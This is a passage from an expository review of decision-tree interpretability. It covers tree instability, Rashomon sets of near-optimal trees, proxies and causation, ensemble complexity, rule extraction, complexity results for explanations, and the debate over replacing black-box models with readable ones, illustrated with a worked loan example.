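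Deeper trees are also less stable, according to *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026), which compared 20 trees for each of 127 datasets. Very small trees can be fairly stable. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes an additive model with a tree of depth two or less for each feature. When the researchers retrained it on five overlapping parts of the data, all five versions had the same tree for 71% of the 376 features. But they counted "no split" as a tree, which makes agreement easier.

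Some parts of a tree are also more reliable than others. *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) compares single trees, trained repeatedly on different parts of a dataset, with a random forest, a model that combines many trees. The single trees always used the forest's two most common features and never its two least common ones. Their use of the features in between varied considerably.

According to *Boosted decision trees* (2022), a review for physicists, a small change in the training sample can produce a drastically different tree, but with enough data the different trees perform equally well. A stable tree may also be a poor one. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) points out that a tree with a single test may have the same split every time and still be inaccurate if the data require three levels of tests.

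Bertsimas and Digalakis propose training many trees on resampled data and choosing one that is close to the others. Across six medical datasets, choosing the most stable of the best candidates instead of the most accurate one improved stability by 38%. But this choice lowered, from 80% to 76%, the chance that the tree ranks a patient with the outcome above one without it.

They also ask how interpretable a model can be if it changes greatly whenever the data change slightly. Räz would answer that this instability makes it harder to learn about the world from the model, but doesn't make a given function harder to understand. He is right about a single tree. The four leaves of the loan tree mean the same thing whether or not correcting two records would have produced a different tree. But if a lender retrains its model every month, its staff's knowledge of the model will keep going out of date,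 so stability still matters to people who have to understand a series of models.

### Listing all the good trees

Bertsimas and Digalakis attribute instability to the existence of many different models with similar predictive power. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give contradictory accounts of a murder. The set of models that predict about equally well is called the Rashomon set.

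Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, define it exactly. They score each tree t much as CART does when pruning, with lower scores being better:

Obj(t) = share of training cases misclassified + λ × (number of leaves)

If t* is the best tree, the Rashomon set contains every tree for which

Obj(t) ≤ (1 + ε) × Obj(t*)

Here λ is the penalty for each leaf and ε is the tolerance. With λ = 0.01, the loan tree scores 0.17 + 0.04 = 0.21. Removing the employment test, which prevents no errors, lowers the score to 0.20. If that is the best possible score, a tolerance of 5% admits every tree that scores up to 0.21. This includes the original tree and a single-leaf tree that approves everyone, which scores 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21. A count of good trees is therefore hard to interpret without knowing λ and ε.

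TreeFARMS, a program by Xin and colleagues, was the first to list every decision tree that scores close to the best one. It builds trees piece by piece and abandons a partial tree once its score would be too high even if the unfinished part made as few errors as the data allow. Xin and colleagues tried it on COMPAS, a much-studied dataset for predicting whether people will be arrested again within two years, which has 6,907 people and 12 yes-or-no features. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, TreeFARMS took three seconds to find about 265,000 trees within 10% of the best score. Halving the penalty and widening the margin to 15% gave 10¹² trees. But for the voting records of 435 members of Congress, only one tree was within 15% of the best.

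The standard method, retraining on resampled data, finds little of this variety. In the same three seconds, it found only about 140 of the good COMPAS trees.

The Rashomon set also limits which trees can become the best when some records are removed. Removing K of n records changes any tree's score by at most K/n, so it changes the gap between two trees by at most 2K/n. If the lender removes any ten of its 1,000 loans, the gap changes by at most 0.02, which is 10% of the best score of 0.20. The new best tree must therefore already have been within 10% of the best score. This holds for programs that find the best tree, but greedy training can produce a tree outside that range.

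Later programs are faster and handle more data. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) introduced SORTD, which lists trees from best to worst, so a user can stop after the first hundred. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that gains speed by allowing the list to be slightly incomplete. On a dataset with 472 yes-or-no features, this program took 35 seconds, while SORTD took more than 34 hours. Where its results could be checked against the full list, it found over 98% of the good trees on average.

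These programs need yes-or-no features, so someone first has to turn a number such as age into a few tests like "under 26". Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *ArborEnum* and found that a coarse choice of thresholds can miss many good trees, along with some important features and some of the cases where good trees give conflicting predictions.

### How far good trees disagree

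Xin and colleagues found that good trees for Monk2, a small artificial dataset, began with a variety of tests rather than differing only lower down. Even the ten best trees had very different structures.

They also calculated how important each feature was in every good tree and reported each feature's lowest and highest values. In a survey about whether people would accept a coupon for a bar, two features describing how often they went to bars were the most important in all the good trees. In COMPAS, the number of earlier offences was very important in some good trees, but we can't tell from this how well other trees could predict while relying on it less.

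Arslan and colleagues measured how much a single tree reveals about which features matter. For each of 29 datasets, they removed one feature at a time and recorded how much worse the best achievable scores became for the best tree alone, the top 100 trees and the top 10,000. The feature ranking from the best tree agreed well (a rank correlation of at least 0.7) with the ranking from the top 10,000 on only five datasets. The ranking from the top 100 did so on 17. The five most important features were more consistent, with the best tree alone identifying nearly the same five on 19 datasets.

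However, the number of good trees overstates their variety, because different diagrams can give the same prediction for every possible input, as the two iris trees do. McTavish and colleagues found a substantial number of such duplicates in the Rashomon sets of four datasets, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev note that duplicates can distort measures of feature importance. McTavish and colleagues show two trees that make identical predictions but assign very different importance to the same features. That difference can't be about the world, because the trees compute the same function. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026) lists some remedies researchers have tried, such as grouping trees by their predictions on the data.

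### Correlated features

In the loan example, overdrafts and missed payments often occur together, so either could be the tree's first test. Once the tree has tested one, the other has less to add and may never appear. Its absence doesn't show that it is unrelated to default.

A tree's decisions can also be related to a feature it never tests. Suppose that 500 applicants live in the north of a city and 500 in the south. In the north, 200 have missed a payment, compared with 100 in the south, and in both areas half of those who missed a payment have debt above 40% of income. The loan tree refuses 100 northern applicants (20%) and 50 southern ones (10%). It refuses northerners twice as often, although it never tests postcode, because missed payments act as a proxy for where people live. Finding out whether a model treats two areas differently requires comparing its decisions for real applicants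 from each, because its tests alone don't show this.

In a linear model, adding a correlated feature can reverse the sign of another feature's weight. Here are four invented groups of borrowers, all the same size.

| Other loans | Debt (% of income) | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5% |
| 1 | 20 | 15% |
| 3 | 30 | 15% |
| 3 | 40 | 25% |

If the number of other loans is the only feature, the best-fitting linear model is

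default rate (%) = 5 + 5 × (other loans)

When the lender adds debt, the model fits all four groups exactly:

default rate (%) = 1 × (debt) − 5 × (other loans)

The weight on other loans has gone from +5 to −5, although the data are the same. The first weight compares people with more loans to people with fewer, who also have less debt. The second compares people with the same debt but different numbers of loans. No two groups in the table have the same debt, so the −5 depends on the assumption that the effects are linear. Both weights correctly describe their own models, but neither shows what would happen if a borrower paid off one of her loans.

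### Why a test is not evidence of a cause

The training algorithm chooses a test because it separates people who defaulted from people who repaid. A cause of default can do that, but so can an early symptom of default or something with the same cause. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 borrowers had lost much of their income, and the lender did not record the loss.

| | Missed a payment | No missed payment |
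|---|---|---|
| Lost income | 108 of 180 defaulted (60%) | 12 of 20 defaulted (60%) |
| Kept income | 12 of 120 defaulted (10%) | 68 of 680 defaulted (10%) |
| All borrowers | 120 of 300 defaulted (40%) | 80 of 700 defaulted (11.4%) |

The algorithm chose its first test from the figures in the bottom row. There, missing a payment appears to more than triple the risk of default, but it makes no difference within either of the two rows above. People who lost their income were more likely to miss a payment and more likely to default. If the lender introduced automatic payments so that nobody missed one, the tree would approve everyone, and just as many people would default.

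The tree remains useful for prediction as long as missed payments and lost income continue to occur together. Similarly, a high level of the enzyme LDH, the first test in the Covid-19 tree, can warn doctors that a patient is in danger, but removing LDH from the blood wouldn't repair the damaged tissue it came from.

More accurate trees would not solve this problem. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, notes that when many models fit equally well, nobody can tell from the fit which of them generated the data. To find out whether missed payments cause defaults, the lender would need either an experiment, such as offering automatic payments to randomly chosen borrowers, or data on the other possible causes and good reasons to think none was missing.

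### What the good trees have in common

Researchers who list good trees also see their variety as useful. If a feature matters in every good tree, as bar visits did in the coupon survey, its importance can't be an accident of which tree the algorithm chose, though it could still be an accident of the data. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) shows how much the set of good models can change between bootstrap samples. In one sample, the importance of one feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so some good models did not need it at all. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which made the feature look essential.

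The study's remedy is to find the good models for many bootstrap samples and combine the results into one distribution of importance for each feature. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends this for questions such as which genes carry unique information about a trait. These distributions are better evidence than a single tree, but they have two limits, which the loan data illustrate. Overdrafts and missed payments can replace each other, so each may be unimportant in some good tree even if every good tree needs one of them. And if lost income is missing from the records, all the good trees may use missed payments, but that would not show that missed payments are a cause.

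A list of good trees also gives experts a choice. Heile and colleagues mention people who want a tree that is fair, uses certain features or agrees with their beliefs about causes. These preferences are hard to build into a training algorithm, but a program can easily check them for each tree on a list. Arslan and colleagues, for example, took the ten million most accurate trees for a dataset and compared how well each recognised positive cases in two groups of people. A loan officer could reject every tree that gives a loan to someone with debts three times their income.

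The chosen tree then contains knowledge that was not in the training data, which may make it safer to use, but it isn't independent evidence for that knowledge. If a doctor picks the one tree in a thousand that predicts higher risk for patients with asthma, that prediction is not further evidence that asthma is dangerous.

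## How does reading the structure fail as trees grow and are combined?

Each extra level of a decision tree adds one test to a path but can double the number of leaves. A full tree, in which every path has d tests, has 2ᵈ − 1 decision nodes and 2ᵈ leaves. The last column of this table is based on a reader spending ten seconds on each decision node.

| Depth | Tests on a path | Decision nodes | Leaves | Time to read every test |
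|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 8 | about a minute |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 1,024 | almost three hours |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,576 | 73 weeks of 40 hours |

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* pointed out that a tree can be large even when a single prediction takes little work. A clerk could still trace any decision of the deepest tree, but nobody could say which kinds of applicant it refuses. Trained trees are rarely full, because each leaf needs at least one training case. The lender's 1,000 loans could therefore produce at most 1,000 leaves, but that still means up to a thousand rules to read instead of four.

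### One decision and the whole model

A local explanation covers a single prediction, and a global explanation covers the whole model. A model can allow one without the other. *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that compares a new case with all the training cases and copies the most common label among the few most similar. Anyone can look at those few cases, but with a large dataset nobody can grasp how the model behaves overall.

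Most of what a reader could learn from the small loan tree was global, because it came from comparing all four leaves. In a full tree of depth 20, the same comparison would involve about a million leaves. Reading only the top of the tree doesn't solve the problem, because after three tests each branch still has 131,072 leaves below it, and they may well include both approvals and refusals.

Even for a single decision, finding out which conditions were needed means examining the rest of the tree. In a full tree of depth twenty, checking whether the first condition on a path was needed means looking at the other side of the first test, which has 524,288 leaves. The applicant's other answers rule out some of these leaves, but usually far from all, so a person can trace the decision unaided but will need a program to find a sufficient reason for it.

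### What a vote adds

An ensemble combines the outputs of many trees. A random forest trains each tree on a different bootstrap sample, chooses each test from a random selection of features, and takes a vote across the trees. A boosted ensemble trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up the outputs of all the trees.

A hundred trees with eight leaves each have 800 leaves in total, fewer than one full tree of depth ten. But every input reaches one leaf in each tree, and the prediction depends on the combination of these leaves. There are up to 8¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

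Many of these combinations are impossible, since no applicant can have debt below 30% in one tree and above 40% in another. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, give a tighter limit. If the trees use Hⱼ different thresholds for feature j, the thresholds divide all possible inputs into

(H₁ + 1) × (H₂ + 1) × … × (Hₚ + 1)

cells, and the ensemble's prediction is constant within each cell. A hundred full trees of depth three contain 700 tests. Spread evenly over ten numerical features, these give 71¹⁰ cells, or about 3 × 10¹⁸. With ten yes-or-no features there would be only 1,024 cells, however many trees the ensemble had.

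A reader can still trace a single prediction by following 300 tests and counting the votes. The 300 conditions also merge into a much shorter statement, because for each feature only the nearest threshold on each side of the applicant's value matters. Ten features give at most twenty bounds, and anybody within them gets the same vote from every tree. But with seventy thresholds per feature, the bounds may be very tight, such as debt between 45.6% and 46.3% of income, so that the statement is true but applies to hardly anyone except the applicant.

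Adding up tree sizes therefore understates how hard an ensemble is to read. Jo and colleagues propose a measure called decision complexity, which counts the decision nodes and leaves in a tree, or across all the trees in a forest. By this measure, a hundred full trees of depth three (1,500) are simpler than one full tree of depth ten (2,047). But a prediction takes only ten tests in the single tree, compared with 300 in the forest, and each leaf of the single tree gives a complete rule, which no leaf in the forest does.

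### Effects scattered across trees

The number of trees is not always the main obstacle. *Model Depth as Panacea and Obfuscator*, an essay on boosted trees, argues that the main one is interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. If every tree has a single test, the model still comes down to one curve per feature, like the explainable boosting machine, however many trees there are. With deeper trees, this no longer works. Here are three small trees from an invented boosted model that adds up points of risk:

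- Tree A adds 20 points if the applicant missed a payment and has debt above 40% of income.
- Tree B subtracts 8 points if she has debt above 40% and has been in her job for less than a year.
- Tree C adds 5 points if she missed a payment and has been in her job for less than a year.

The effect of debt rising above 40% then depends on the other two features.

| Missed payment | Under a year in job | Change in points |
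|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | +20 |
| No | Yes | −8 |
| Yes | Yes | +12 |

No single tree contains the last figure. Someone who read only tree A would think that high debt always counts by the same amount against people who missed a payment. In an ensemble with 700 tests and ten features, each feature appears in 70 tests on average, and its effect at each of them may depend on the tests above and below.

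Some interactions come from the way a model combines effects. In the essay's example, a small red gemstone costs $100, a small blue one $200, a big red one $300 and a big blue one $600. A model that adds effects needs trees with two tests, because being blue adds $100 to the price of a small stone but $300 to that of a big one. A model that multiplies effects needs only one test per tree, since being blue doubles the price and being big triples it. The essay's examples are artificial, so they show that depth can be avoided but not how often.

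### Grouping trees and extracting rules

Since nobody can read a whole forest, researchers have looked for ways to read a selection from it. Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation*, sort the trees into groups of similar ones. They turn each tree into its rules, and each rule into a range for every feature. For two ranges of the same feature, the distance is

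1 − (length of the overlap) / (length of the longer range)

If one rule covers debt from 40% to 100% and another from 50% to 100%, their distance on that feature is 1 − 50/60, or about 0.17. The distance between two rules is the average of these distances over all features. The measure then matches each rule in one tree with the closest rule in the other that predicts the same class, and averages the distances between the matched rules. Trees that have the same rules but apply the tests in a different order therefore count as identical.

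Sondag and colleagues tried the method on a forest that classified glass samples into six types, using nine features, with 84% accuracy. In two groups of trees, the first test was always on barium. In a third, it was often on magnesium or sodium, and the rules were more complicated. A single summary tree would have hidden this difference. But the groups don't show how the votes combine, and the reader has to compare several summaries. In a user study with only two experts, both could identify the most important features and judge the forest's overall accuracy. When asked why the forest misclassified one type of glass, they found several factors but weren't sure they had enough information. One of them also couldn't tell how well the groups represented the forest.

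Another approach is to treat every path in every tree as a candidate rule and keep only a small number of them. The program inTrees first removes unnecessary conditions from the rules. It then builds a list by repeatedly choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the cases that no earlier rule covers. Because it measures errors against the true outcomes, its list may disagree with the forest's predictions. The list is also readable only if it is short. *A survey and taxonomy of methods interpreting random forest models* (2024) describes if-then rules as probably the most natural format for people, provided that there are not too many and they are not too long.

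*RCProb* (2026) measured how much performance is lost when rules are extracted from forests. The original forests had an average macro-F1 of 0.85, a measure of classification accuracy that weights every class equally and has a maximum of 1. DFT, the extraction method with the smallest rule sets, reached only 0.54. RCProb, the study's own method, gave the best probabilities of the readable models. Its average log-loss, a penalty for giving the true outcome a low probability, was 0.44, compared with 0.30 for the forests. This means that RCProb typically gave the true outcome a probability of 64%, and the forests 74%. But RCProb was indistinguishable from an ordinary decision tree in classification, agreement with the forest and number of rules, and the tree took far less computation to train. If that holds more widely, extracting rules from a forest has little advantage for someone who only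 needs classifications.

*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) measures how much of a forest's structure survives as the percentage of trees that have at least one complete path among the extracted rules. This standard is lenient, because a tree with eight paths counts as represented even if seven are missing.

In the broadest comparison, *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) tested 12 methods on 11 simulations and 67 benchmark datasets. No method was best for every purpose. For classification, inTrees did best overall on the benchmarks, but a method that picks the most typical tree in the forest came closest to the forest's use of features in the simulations. That tree may be deep, and some of its tests may use features unrelated to the outcome. A third method builds a new tree, choosing each test to match the forest's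 structure as closely as possible. It produced the most compact models, though it doesn't directly aim to match the forest's predictions. Mairhöfer and colleagues warn that a model can closely match a forest's predictions while using different features, and so give a misleading account of how the forest works.

### One tree that does the same

A single tree can give the same prediction as the ensemble for every possible input. Vidal and colleagues find such a tree by working on blocks of cells. If all the cells in a block have the same prediction, the block needs no test. Otherwise, the program tries every way of cutting the block in two and keeps the cut that leads to the shallowest tree. It stores the answer for each block to avoid solving it again.

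They prove that finding the smallest single tree that matches an ensemble is NP-hard, and so is checking that a given tree matches it. Even so, their program found the smallest tree for many real datasets. This tree's depth never exceeds the sum of the depths of the ensemble's trees, and is usually less. But *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) notes that such trees contain many regions that do little to classify samples.

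A single tree can also be much harder to read than the ensemble it replaces. Suppose a lender has 21 yes-or-no warning signs, and 21 trees that each test one sign and vote to refuse if it is present. The rule "refuse anyone with at least 11 warning signs" describes the whole ensemble. An equivalent single tree must keep testing until it finds 11 signs present or 11 absent, so it needs at least 705,432 leaves. Here the global explanation is shorter than the local one, because a sufficient reason for any one refusal has to list 11 signs.

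### Measuring interpretability by computation

These examples make it hard to rank types of model by size. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, suggest comparing them by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about their predictions. They consider models with yes-or-no features and two possible outputs, and ask four questions:

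- **Smallest change:** can changing at most k features reverse the prediction?
- **Checking a reason:** is a given set of features sufficient for the prediction?
- **Smallest reason:** is there a sufficient set with at most k features?
- **Counting:** if some features are fixed, how many of the possible inputs get a positive prediction?

| Question | Trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
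| Smallest change | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Checking a reason | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Smallest reason | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. No known method solves NP-complete problems fast in every case, but a "yes" is easy to verify given a solution. For coNP-complete problems, a "no" is easy to verify given a counterexample, such as an input that shows a set of features isn't sufficient. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, and #P-complete problems involve counting solutions instead of finding one. This ranking depends on standard but unproven assumptions, such as P ≠ NP.

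Barceló and colleagues call one type of model more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question falls into an easier complexity class for the first type. By this measure, trees are more interpretable than neural networks on all four questions, and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks on the first three. The results for trees also cover diagrams whose branches can rejoin. Neural networks are hard to analyse because they can compute any logical formula. A unit that computes max(0, x + y − 1) outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and one that computes max(0, 1 − x) turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Questions about networks are therefore at least as hard as the same questions about formulas. Under further assumptions, finding the smallest change is also harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

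### Why trees and linear models trade places

Neither trees nor linear models are clearly easier to interpret, because each makes a different question easy to answer. Suppose a linear model gives 5 points for a missed payment, 3 for high debt, 2 for a new job and 1 for a recent move, and refuses anyone with at least 6 points. To find the smallest set of features that guarantees refusal for an applicant with all four, we add her features from most points to fewest. The missed payment has the most points, but its 5 fall short of 6, so no single feature is enough. Adding high debt brings the total to 8, which guarantees refusal whatever the other two answers are. The same procedure works for any linear model, because each feature contributes separately to the total.

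In a tree, features don't contribute separately to the prediction. A set of features is sufficient if their values rule out every leaf with a different prediction. The features that individually rule out the most of these leaves don't necessarily belong to the smallest sufficient set. Checking one set takes a single pass through the leaves, but there may be an enormous number of sets to check. Izza and colleagues' procedure for shortening a path avoids this search by finding a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, though it may not be the smallest.

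Counting the inputs that lead to a given decision, by contrast, is easier for a tree than for a linear model. The leaves of a tree don't overlap, so a program can count the inputs at each leaf with that decision and add them up. If we treat the three tests in the loan tree as yes-or-no features, there are eight possible combinations, and the refusal leaf covers two of them. For the linear model with four features, we have to find out which of the 16 combinations reach 6 points. Eight do: the seven that include the missed payment and at least one other feature, and the one that has only the other three features. With fifty features there would be about 10¹⁵ combinations, and no known shortcut works for all possible weights.

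The difference is smaller in practice than it looks in the table. Barceló and colleagues show that counting is manageable for linear models if the weights are small whole numbers, and that a program can approximate the count efficiently for any weights.

The order also depends on whether the question is about one prediction (local) or all of them (global). In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) look for the smallest set of features that determines the model's prediction for every input. For the loan tree, this set is missed payments and debt. They prove that any model has only one such set from which no feature can be removed, and that for trees a program can find it quickly by comparing pairs of leaves. Finding the smallest reason for one prediction is harder, because a prediction can have exponentially many reasons.

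For linear models, the global question of whether a feature can ever change a decision is the hard one. Suppose a model gives 4 points for each of two features and 1 point for a third, and refuses at 4 points or more. The first two features can only add up to 0, 4 or 8, so the extra point never changes a decision, even though its weight isn't zero. With many features, checking whether a small weight can ever matter means checking whether some combination of the others falls just short of the threshold. This is the same kind of problem as subset-sum, which asks whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total and is NP-complete. So a reader who can see all of a linear model's weights still can't always tell which features affect its decisions.

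### Few trees and few linear models

Combining trees makes these questions harder. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) examine the same four questions for ensembles in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*. Checking a reason and finding the smallest change are both fast for one tree, but for an ensemble of trees they become coNP-complete and NP-complete, respectively. Finding the smallest reason, already NP-complete for one tree, becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete. An ensemble of neural networks is no harder in this sense than a single network, because the networks can easily be merged into one.

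The questions remain hard even when every tree is limited to a small fixed size, because each tree can represent one condition of a logical puzzle and the vote can require all the conditions to hold at once.

Reducing the number of trees does help. To check whether a set of features is sufficient, a program can go through every combination of one leaf from each tree, discard those whose leaves contradict each other or the fixed features, and look for one that changes the vote. Three trees with 1,000 leaves each have a billion combinations, which a computer can handle. The hundred trees with eight leaves each have up to 2 × 10⁹⁰, although they have far fewer leaves in total. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter. This advice is for people who will analyze the model with software, since a person can't read three trees with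 1,000 leaves each either. Using fewer trees may also reduce accuracy, because forests get much of their accuracy from averaging over many trees.

Explanations can become hard to compute with just two linear models. For a single linear model, we can find the most extreme score an applicant could get by setting each free feature to its most favourable value. But suppose a lender requires approval from two linear models, one of which approves scores of at least 1,000 and the other scores of at most 1,000. An application then succeeds only if its score is exactly 1,000, and finding out whether anyone could be approved means solving the subset-sum problem. Bassan and colleagues use this problem to prove that checking a reason and finding the smallest change are hard for two linear models. They also prove that finding the smallest reason reaches the highest level of difficulty with five linear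 models.

The proof for two models depends on weights with many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can list all the pairs of scores that the two models can reach and find the answer quickly. The result therefore applies to the worst case, and two scorecards with points from 1 to 10 would not be a serious problem.

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* examines in more detail which limits reduce the work. If only the number of trees is limited, the work still rises steeply with each additional tree. With 1,000 leaves per tree, a fourth tree multiplies the number of combinations by 1,000, and probably no method avoids this kind of growth. If both the number and the size of the trees are limited, the work grows only moderately as features are added. Size can be measured by the number of leaves with the rarer prediction, so a tree with 1,000 approval leaves and three refusal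 leaves counts as small.

According to the same study, finding a sufficient reason is hard even for a single rule list in which every rule is short. Limiting both the number of lists and the number of rules in each makes the problem manageable.

### What hardness for a computer means for people

All these results describe how the work grows in the worst case, and a problem can be NP-complete even when most cases people meet are easy. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) describes a program that lists the sufficient reasons for predictions by trained forests. The researchers ran it on up to 100 test cases from each dataset, and its way of representing forests scaled very well with the number of trees. Finding the smallest reason is also NP-complete for trees in general, but anyone can do it for a tree with four leaves.

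A program can answer questions about a model quickly even when a person can't understand the model. For a full tree of depth 20, a program can quickly find the smallest change that would reverse a refusal, check a proposed reason and count the approvals, but the tree is still too large for a person to read. A complexity class describes only how fast the number of steps grows as the model gets larger, while the effort a person needs depends on the actual number of steps. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), people took longer as the number of operations rose.

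If no fast general method exists for finding the smallest reason in a tree, no reading technique can find it quickly and reliably in every large tree. People can still find good reasons that aren't the smallest, recognise a pattern such as "at least 11 of 21 warning signs", or accept an approximate answer.

Barceló and colleagues describe their work as a study of how a formal measure corresponds to common opinion about which models are interpretable, and they don't claim that the measure is the right definition. It agrees fairly well with common opinion that neural networks are hard to explain. It is less helpful for choosing between a tree and a linear model, where the answer depends on which question someone wants to ask.

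## Can a small readable model replace or stand in for a larger one?

A lender whose ensemble is too large to read can replace it with a small model. The small model gives people an exact explanation of the lender's decisions, but it may be less accurate than the ensemble. Alternatively, the lender can keep using the ensemble to make decisions and train a small model to imitate it for people to read. This keeps the ensemble's accuracy, but the model people read is not the one used to make decisions.

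### The case for replacement

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known argument for replacing a black box with a readable model. She argues that if an explanation matched the black box completely, nobody would need the black box, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and people who can't tell when it is wrong have no good reason to trust either the explanation or the black box.

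The first step is too strong, because the rule "Refuse anyone with at least 11 of the 21 warning signs" describes a vote of 21 trees exactly. Rudin would reply that the lender should use the rule instead of the trees. Sufficient reasons are a harder case for her, because a program can give an exact reason for one decision of a model that nobody could read as a whole. But for a large ensemble, finding such a reason can take a very long time.

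Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. A program called CORELS, trained on records from Broward County in Florida, produced a rule list that is about as accurate:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
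3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The short list also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry questionnaires will contain at least one error. A judge can also see that the list leaves out how serious the current charge is. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

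Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin thinks it would be readable if the company published it. The comparison with COMPAS is therefore a good argument against secrecy, but weak evidence on whether large learned models predict better than small ones. A 2018 credit-scoring competition is more relevant. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, but according to Rudin the readable models predicted just as well, and an additive model won a prize.

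She also argues that reading a model can make it more accurate, because people find mistakes in the data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought much larger improvements.

Rudin accepts that some high-stakes task might need a black box, though she had not come across such a task. She asks for a direct comparison, suggesting that any organisation introducing a black box should have to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Her stricter proposal would forbid black boxes for certain decisions wherever a readable model performs as well.

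### Testing a model instead of reading it

Some philosophers of medicine think that a model's readability matters much less than its results. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes this view, called reliabilism, and argues against it. Alex John London compares medical models with drugs, which doctors prescribe without always knowing how they work. He accepts a model that nobody can read if a randomised trial shows that patients do better when doctors use it. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma accept a wider range of evidence, including validation, robustness tests, expert knowledge and a record of successful use.

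Grote objects that trial results carry over to new hospitals less reliably for models than for drugs. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease did better than specialists during its development, but in a Thai hospital, poor lighting produced many images that it couldn't grade. Models for diagnosing Covid-19 from chest X-rays turned out to rely on text markers and the position of patients' shoulders. Knowing what a model relies on gives people a better chance of catching such faults early and helps doctors judge when to overrule it.

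Yet Grote thinks a small tree or regression model is unlikely to be an equal substitute for a neural network that performs extremely well, as the best image models do. He prefers neural networks with some readable parts. His main example is a 2021 network that judges lesions in mammograms by comparing parts of an image with typical cases. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, radiologists scored 0.91 and the network scored about 0.84. Grote says it is unclear how the network compares with an unrestricted one, or whether doctors make fewer mistakes with it, and that his approach needs evidence on both points.

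London would be satisfied if patients did better in a trial. Grote wants the model to perform well from one hospital to the next, and the doctors who use it to make fewer errors. He accepts that new networks could refute the claim that readable models are just as accurate. Even then, he would lean towards a model whose behavior is known and stable over one that performs very well in some conditions but can fail badly in others.

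A hospital could meet both demands by testing a readable model in a trial. The two sides need to disagree only where the readable model predicts less accurately than the larger one, so the size of that gap matters a lot.

### How much accuracy does a readable model cost?

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran what they believe is the most extensive comparison of readable models to date. They tested 16 combinations of method and task on 216 real datasets, 137 with a number to predict and 79 with a yes-or-no outcome. They limited ordinary decision trees to a depth of six because deeper ones would be hard to interpret.

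The explainable boosting machine, the additive model built from tiny trees, was best at predicting numbers. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was close behind, and ordinary trees and plain linear models were in the lowest group. For yes-or-no outcomes, the explainable boosting machine had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly, but the rest had no clear order. When one feature was strongly correlated with the number being predicted, all the methods did about equally well.

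Billa and colleagues also tested the models on outcomes unlike those in the training data. When the outcome was a number, they held back a quarter of its range, such as the highest values, and tested on that quarter. Trees fell in the ranking. One likely reason is that each leaf predicts an average of training cases, so a tree can't predict a value higher than any it was trained on. Grote hopes that simpler models will be more stable in new settings, but this result suggests the opposite for small trees.

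The benchmark includes no black boxes, so it can't show how much accuracy people give up by choosing a readable model. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares both kinds of model directly, using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On 24 real datasets, LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted trees, averaged 0.9094 and the explainable boosting machine 0.9080, a difference of about 14 pairs in 10,000. On 16 artificial datasets, the explainable boosting machine beat the boosted trees by about half a percentage point.

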